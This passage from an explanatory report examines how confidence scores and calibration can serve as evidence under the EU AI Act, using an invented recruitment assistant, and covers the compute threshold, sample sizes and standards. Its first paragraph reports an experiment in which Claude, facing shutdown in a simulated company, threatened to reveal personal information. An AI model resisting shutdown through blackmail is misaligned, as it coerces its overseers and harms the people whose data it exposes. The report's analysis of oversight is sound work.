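When an agent acts on its own, there may be nobody to read an uncertainty warning. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. Some failures also don't involve a doubtful answer. In one experiment they describe, Claude was working in a simulated company and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Claude had identified its assigned goal correctly,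 so a score for factual correctness would have been the wrong way to detect the problem.

### Whether an assessor can check it

An assessor can check part of the argument by recomputing the error rate above the threshold from the logged scores, the verdicts and the recruiters' marks. But that rate describes only the cases the company sampled, and it depends on how the company sampled them. It can't show how the score behaves under a disturbance that nobody tested.

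The assessor may also lack the access needed to reproduce the company's uncertainty score. If the company computes the score from repeated answers, an outside assessor can repeat the procedure through the same commercial interface, as long as the laboratory still offers that version of the model. But to reproduce a score based on hidden states, the assessor needs access to the model itself.

The 2026 amendments to the Act help in one situation, where a company makes someone else's AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for purposes such as testing. This might apply if the recruitment company built its assistant from a finished general-purpose chatbot. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified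 that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

There are also few agreed methods. European Parliament Research lists no finished standard on accuracy or robustness. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that external evaluation of models is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Two competent assessors could therefore test the same confidence score with different disturbances, graders and measures. Their results would be comparable only if the company specified these choices before the test.

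Verification is still possible, but the claim must be specific. The general claim that a model can detect its own errors is too vague to check, but an assessor could check a claim that at most a given share of unreviewed verdicts are wrong on blurred scans from a named population.

### A metric, a safeguard and a monitoring signal

The company can use the same score as a metric that describes the system, as a safeguard that decides which verdicts go out, or as a signal that conditions have changed. Each use supports different legal requirements:

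| Role of the score | Accuracy | Robustness | Oversight | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric in the documentation | Adds detail, but can't replace the error rate | Relevant only if measured under disturbance | Helps people judge how far to trust the score | Strong support |
| Safeguard with a threshold | Can raise the accuracy of released verdicts, not of the model | Direct support, if it works under disturbance | Direct support, if reviewers act well | Little, unless the provider explains the rule |
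| Monitoring signal | Can't measure it without labelled cases | Can reveal some changes | Helps people notice anomalies | Leaves a record |

A good calibration figure is especially easy to mistake for evidence of robustness. Compare two invented versions of the assistant, each of which gives all its verdicts on a particular kind of scan the same confidence:

| Version | Clear scans: right | Clear scans: confidence | Blurred scans: right | Blurred scans: confidence |
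|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Y | 88% | 0.99 | 87% | 0.99 |

Version X is perfectly calibrated on both clear and blurred scans, with an ECE of 0, but blurring lowers its accuracy by 30 percentage points. Version Y loses only one point of accuracy, although it is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.11 on clear scans and 0.12 on blurred ones. Ranking the two versions by calibration error would therefore put X first, even though Y is more robust to blurring.

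The order can change again once the company adds human review. Suppose that 10% of scans are blurred and that recruiters correct every wrong verdict they review. If verdicts with confidence below 0.80 go to review, recruiters see all of X's verdicts on blurred scans and none on clear ones, and 91% of the verdicts employers receive are right. Y's confidence is always the same, so the company can only choose a random 10% of its verdicts for review. That yields about 89%, slightly less than with X, although X is more fragile on its own.

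If a client's scanner then breaks and blurs everything, X refers every application to recruiters, which is safe as long as the client has enough of them. Y continues without help at 87%. Which version is more robust depends on whether the provider counts the recruiters as part of the system, and on how many are available. Article 15 allows organisational measures, so the provider can count them, but it should then show that they exist and can handle the load.

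Using the score for monitoring fits the part of Article 14 that refers to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The sudden drop in confidence on the invented client C's applications would be such an anomaly. But steady scores don't prove the consistent performance that Article 15 requires, and confidence can rise as accuracy falls. For example, applicants who fill their CVs with phrases that tend to produce a "shown" verdict may raise the assistant's confidence that they hold a qualification they lack, and an alarm triggered only by falling confidence would not detect this.

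### The compute dilemma

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe a dilemma for model developers. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. They fear that developers will avoid uncertainty estimation, even though it reduces risk, because the extra computation could take a model over this threshold and bring stricter duties.

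They have in mind methods such as ensembles, typically with five members, and they measure the members' disagreement by the variance of their predictions.

To see the cost, take a model with 100 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens. The Commission's guidelines estimate training computation for some large models as

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. This gives $6 \times 10^{11} \times 5 \times 10^{12} = 3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold. Five such models take $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which is above it.

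With five members, the dilemma arises only if a single model takes between $2 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ operations, because below that range the whole ensemble stays under the threshold, and above it even one model exceeds the threshold.

Many methods avoid the problem because they add computation when people use the model but not during training. These include sampling ten answers, asking for a stated confidence, reading token probabilities and Monte Carlo dropout, which usually takes 10 to 50 passes per prediction according to Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova. The guidelines also exclude computation for purely diagnostic work such as evaluations, so measuring calibration doesn't count. Training a model to state calibrated confidence does count, because it updates the model's parameters, but a short final stage would rarely add much to the total.

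It is less clear whether a full ensemble counts as one model. Under the guidelines, a provider who merges or averages the weights of several models must count the computation used to train them all. The guidelines don't mention ensembles that keep their members separate and combine only their outputs. A provider could argue that a five-member ensemble is five models, each below the threshold, because the Act refers to the computation used for a model's own training. But the guidelines' general rule covers all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, and customers would receive a single product whose answers depend on all five members. A cautious provider would plan for the combined total. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

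A provider may be able to avoid the threshold through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the models being imitated, so a provider could train the five-member ensemble, distil it into a single model and leave the ensemble's $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations out of the count. It would still have to count the computation used to generate any private training data for the new model, including data it discarded. It would also have to test whether the single model had kept the ensemble's ability to detect doubtful cases.

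Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and it can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model, so it would probably reject the argument that the extra computation served only to reduce risk. Evidence that five averaged copies of a modest model are still far less capable than the most advanced models would have a better chance. The provider's duties apply while the Commission decides.

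The threshold is still $10^{25}$, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can amend the figure through a delegated act, without a new law. By July 2025, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ would exempt the five-model ensemble in the example, but the same problem would arise for models ten times larger.

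The recruitment company doesn't train a general-purpose model, so the threshold doesn't limit its choice of method. Uncertainty estimation mainly requires the company to generate repeated answers and use recruiters' time.

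## What a usable evidence file would contain

Repeated answers and recruiters' marks count as evidence only if the company records them in a form that an authority can check later. The AI Act divides this record among several documents. Authorities read the technical documentation, which includes a monitoring plan that sets out what the company will check after release. Employers receive the instructions for use. Logs record what the assistant did with each application.

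The file should open with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. In the harder test batch, recruiters found 60 errors among the 600 verdicts to which the assistant gave a confidence of 0.95. If the assistant releases only verdicts at that confidence without review, the company could claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 13% of released verdicts are wrong about the applicant's documents. An employer may not accept that error rate, but it can weigh it against the cost of reviewing more applications. An ECE of 0.07 would help the employer much less with that decision.

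The rest of the file supports the claim or limits it:

| Part of the file | Content for the recruitment assistant | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Error limit, confidence level, definition of an error | Technical documentation, instructions for use |
| Conditions of use | Languages, certificate types, issuing countries, scan quality | Technical documentation, instructions for use |
| Method and version | Model, prompt, temperature, scoring method, recalibration rule | Technical documentation |
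| Labelled test data | Source, dates, sampling method, who marked the cases | Technical documentation |
| Results | Calibration and risk-coverage curves, overall and by subgroup | Technical documentation, main figures in the instructions |
| Named shifts | Blurred scans, missing pages, unfamiliar certificates | Technical documentation, known weaknesses in the instructions |
| Abstention rule | Threshold, plus certificate types that always go to a recruiter | Technical documentation, instructions for use |
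| Human review | Errors corrected, right verdicts overturned, time per case | Technical documentation, staffing needs in the instructions |
| Logging | Versions, verdict, score, referral, recruiter's decision | Logs |
| Re-testing | Triggers, sample sizes, deadlines, who can stop automatic release | Monitoring plan |

The labelled test data must not include applications that the company used to write the prompt, fit the recalibration rule or choose the threshold. Recruiters should label the test applications without seeing the assistant's verdict. Two recruiters should label some of them independently, because the company can't credibly claim an error rate far below the rate at which its recruiters disagree.

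Every result also needs the number of the test run that produced it. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for reviewing language models at the bank BNP Paribas. The team had found that staff wrote release documents after the tests, so the documents could stop matching the results as engineers repeated or updated the runs. The file should also record the model's settings for each request. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) audited a financial advice chatbot whose operators ran it at a temperature of 0.7 without logging this for each request. Two identical questions could get contradictory advice, and the logs would not show why.

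### How many accepted verdicts to check

Suppose a client wants at most 2% of released verdicts to be wrong. The company draws $n$ released verdicts at random, and recruiters check them all. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors would be $0.98^n$. The company needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

and it has to check 149 verdicts without finding an error. If it finds one, it can't just discard the case or add a few more until the result looks better. It could instead have planned a larger sample that allows for some errors:

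| Errors allowed | Released verdicts to check | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |

Even an assistant with half the permitted error rate would usually fail these tests, so a company that expects a true error rate of 1% should plan a much larger sample. The assistant in the example would almost certainly fail, because 10% of its released verdicts are wrong and a sample of 149 would contain about 15 errors.

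The calculation assumes that recruiters notice every error. If they miss half, a sample with no recorded errors supports an error limit no lower than 4%. The calculation also assumes that the sample is drawn at random from all the verdicts the claim covers. Checking 149 verdicts from one helpful client provides little evidence about other clients' verdicts, and a separate claim for nursing registrations needs its own sample of 149.

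An employer can run this kind of audit with its own recruiters, without access to the model or any information from the supplier about how the assistant computes its score.

### A group that the average hides

Suppose 5% of applications carry unfamiliar foreign certificates. The assistant gives all its verdicts on them a confidence of 0.95, but only 60% are right. The other 95% of applications behave as in the original test, with an ECE of 0.07. Because the assistant is overconfident at every level in both groups, their errors don't cancel, and the overall figure is the weighted average

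$$0.95 \times 0.07 + 0.05 \times 0.35 = 0.084$$

The ECE rises by only 0.014, although the gap for applicants with these certificates is 0.35. With 1,000 applications, chance alone gives the ECE a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the company could easily dismiss the rise as noise.

The effect on errors is larger among released verdicts. The assistant now releases verdicts on 620 of 1,000 applications, including all 50 with unfamiliar certificates. Those 50 make up 8% of released verdicts but account for about 20 of the 77 errors, or 26%. A stricter claim about the overall error rate could also be true despite this problem. If 5% of released verdicts concerned such certificates, 40% of those were wrong and all the others were right, the overall error rate would be 2%.

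A random sample of 149 released verdicts would contain only about 12 from this group, so the company should sample the group separately. Fifty cases would be enough to expose the problem. If 30 were right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 0.46 to 0.72, far below the stated 0.95. Showing that a repaired assistant meets a 2% limit would take more cases.

Once the company knows about the group, it can refer every application whose certificate type isn't on an approved list. This adds only 50 reviews per 1,000 applications and brings the error rate among released verdicts back from 12.4% to 10%.

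### Tests under named shifts

The company also has to say which changes in conditions it tested. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), draft international standard 24029-3, separates difficult inputs within a system's intended domain from inputs outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, for which background noise tests robustness within the domain and Austrian German tests it outside. For the recruitment assistant, a blurred domestic licence would fall within the domain, and a certificate from a country not listed in the instructions would fall outside. Testing foreign certificates doesn't commit the company to supporting them, but it lets employers know what happens if applicants submit them anyway.

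Under the draft, testers must examine disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. The assistant might handle blurred scans and foreign certificates but fail on blurred scans of foreign certificates. Some of these tests need no labelled answers. If the company swaps neighbouring letters in an application without altering its meaning and the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence, because both verdicts may be wrong.

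For each shift, the file should report the error rate among released verdicts and the share of applications that the assistant refers. Reporting the error rate alone would favour an assistant that referred almost everything.

### What existing guidance contains on confidence

DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is a document on uncertainty estimation from Germany's standards body, DIN. It contains requirements and recommendations on calibration, overconfidence, statistical confidence and the integration of uncertainty estimates into a system. An annex lists calibration metrics and recalibration methods. The document covers natural language processing, but its worked examples are a drone landing and traffic sign recognition. According to its scope, it does not specify the uncertainty criteria necessary for safety functions or health protection. A provider can therefore use it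 to decide what to measure, but not how much uncertainty is acceptable.

One of the document's example approaches, the uncertainty wrapper, would suit the hidden group. A wrapper estimates uncertainty from outside the model, using information about the situation the model is working in. For the assistant, a wrapper could sort applications by issuing country and scan quality, then give each group the error rate that recruiters had measured for it. The estimate would be high for unfamiliar foreign certificates, even when the model is confident about them. Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute behind much of the work on wrappers, recommends the document in *DIN SPEC 92005*, but it also supplied the deputy chair of the group that wrote it.

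An international counterpart is still far from publication. ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, planned as TS 25223, became a registered project in August 2024 and was still at that stage in May 2026. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, is structured much like the German document. The stated reason for the project is that existing AI standards don't treat uncertainty estimation in detail.

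ISO/IEC 24029-3 is further along, since voting on the draft closed in April 2026. It treats low entropy across all predictions and low variance under Monte Carlo dropout as signs of greater robustness. This is risky advice for language models, which can repeat the same error every time. An assistant that answered "shown" to every application would have low entropy. The draft is more useful where ISO/IEC accept that organisational measures can make a system robust. Testers can then check whether the system detects a disturbance correctly and hands control to an operator, which is how the recruitment company uses its confidence score.

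Researchers who turn the Act into tests disagree about which legal requirement calibration supports. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) measures ECE using models' own assessments of their trivia answers and using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. It files both measurements under interpretability, which it connects to Articles 13 and 14. Its robustness tests measure how performance changes when a question is misspelled, paraphrased or written in another dialect. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) puts calibration under technical robustness and safety, alongside drift detection and fallback to a human.

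Guldimann and colleagues' classification fits the evidence better because a well-calibrated model can still be fragile. However, Buscemi and colleagues are right to connect confidence with fallback.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit for providers of recruitment software built on another company's language model. They worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to break Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. They suggest calibration across groups as one way to justify the choice of evaluation metrics, and checking it would have exposed the problem with the foreign certificates. They have not yet evaluated the toolkit with users in real conditions.

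| Guidance or tool | Treatment of confidence or calibration | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Requirements, recommendations and a list of metrics | No criteria for safety functions or health protection |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Planned guidance on uncertainty estimation | No published text |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Low entropy as a sign of robustness | User sets and justifies it before testing |
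| COMPL-AI | ECE on general benchmarks, under interpretability | No legal standing |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Calibration check, under robustness | None |
| Punzi and colleagues | Calibration across groups as sample evidence | Provider justifies its choice |
| VERA | ECE on a general exam, as a separate requirement | Score bands chosen as policy |
| Paul and Nandy | Robustness measured by pass rates under attack | Formula with recorded inputs |

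COMPL-AI and VERA can help a company compare models before it chooses one, but they can't replace tests on job applications.

### Who chooses the pass mark

Until a harmonised standard sets limits, the provider chooses the pass mark and has to defend it. The provider should at least choose it before seeing the results. Under ISO/IEC 24029-3, testers set the threshold in advance based on the task, the context and accepted good practice, and the system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold.

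Paul and Nandy make the choice explicit with a formula:

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

$\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. If the recruitment company claims that 90% of released verdicts on blurred scans are right, tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and accepts a floor of 85%, the pass mark is 87%. The software records all three inputs and their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

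One weakness of the formula is that a lower claim makes the test easier, until the pass mark reaches the floor. If the company had claimed only 86%, its pass mark would have been 85%. The floor is therefore important, but no benchmark currently provides one for checking certificates. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their thresholds rest on expert judgment for now.

The company could find a better reference point by having recruiters judge the same applications without the assistant. If the recruiters are wrong on 3% of the applications, a 13% error limit for unreviewed verdicts will be hard to defend, even if the company declared it honestly. If they are wrong on 12%, the limit will be easier to defend, although the assistant might still treat some groups much worse than the recruiters do.

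VERA shows how much a published score can depend on such choices. Its dashboard combines four requirements into a "Trust Factor" out of 100 and colours the result using thresholds of 40 and 70. Quériaux and colleagues say these thresholds are policy choices, not properties of the Act. Calibration has its own row in the dashboard but doesn't affect the Trust Factor.

### When the supplier hides probabilities

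A missing measurement can end up in a report as a good result. Quériaux and colleagues tested four open models through a connection that did not expose token probabilities, so the dashboard's robustness test fell back on a simpler check, which gave every model a perfect 1.000. Robustness makes up a fifth of the Trust Factor, so 20 of Mistral 7B's 67 points came from a constant. The substitution is marked in the detailed table but not in the headline score. The recruitment company's file would be more useful if it recorded "not measured" instead of a substitute value.

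The company can still compute a score from repeated answers or stated confidence, or use an open model of its own to check the verdicts. It can also ask the supplier for more, but the Act gives it limited means to obtain it. Punzi and colleagues point out that the detailed documentation listed in Annex XI goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Companies that build on the model receive the shorter set in Annex XII, which describes the model and its development only in general terms.

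A firm can use the written agreement under Article 25 to ask for token probabilities, notice of changes and a period during which the old version stays available. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for such agreements, but according to Punzi and colleagues it has not yet published any. A small recruitment firm will have little bargaining power against a large laboratory. If the laboratory refuses, the firm may have to choose another model or narrow its claim.

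An employer that uses the finished assistant is a step further from the model than the company is. Before buying, it can ask for error rates by certificate type and for the exact versions the company tested. Afterwards, it can audit released verdicts itself and insist on contractual notice whenever the company or its supplier changes the model.

### When the model changes

A supplier's update can invalidate the file, because its threshold and calibration results are for the old version. In one of their questions, Punzi and colleagues ask providers to identify events in third-party systems that could cause errors, such as model updates, service outages and changes in output behaviour. The evidence they suggest includes version control, a fallback procedure and monitoring for unusual outputs.

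If the supplier offers fixed versions, the company should use one and record its name with every verdict. It should also run the same set of reference applications regularly, in case the model changes without notice. By the earlier sample-size calculation, if an update alters 2% of verdicts, a random set of 149 applications will include at least one altered verdict with 95% probability. Verdicts can also differ between runs of an unchanged model, so the company first has to measure how many normally do.

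The reference applications show that behaviour has changed, and their labels give an early indication of whether it has got worse. But the company needs a fresh sample before the new version releases any verdicts. It can have the new version judge current applications while recruiters decide all of them, then compare the results. For the assistant in the example, this raises reviews from 400 to 1,000 per 1,000 applications, so the company should tell employers in the instructions to plan for the extra work.

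The parts of the system around the model also need monitoring. The company behind Paul and Nandy's chatbot rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the hallucination rate rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model's weights hadn't changed. Nobody had planned a new assessment for such a case. Comparing digital fingerprints of the collection would catch the first rebuild. Paul and Nandy also treat changes to prompts, small added sets of weights and the distribution of outputs as triggers for a new assessment. The recruitment assistant's equivalent of the document collection is the register of valid certificates.

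Some triggers come from outside the software, such as a change in the law on old forklift licences. Rerunning the reference applications won't reveal them, so the monitoring plan must name someone who follows such changes, corrects the labels and can stop automatic release until recruiters have checked the affected applications.
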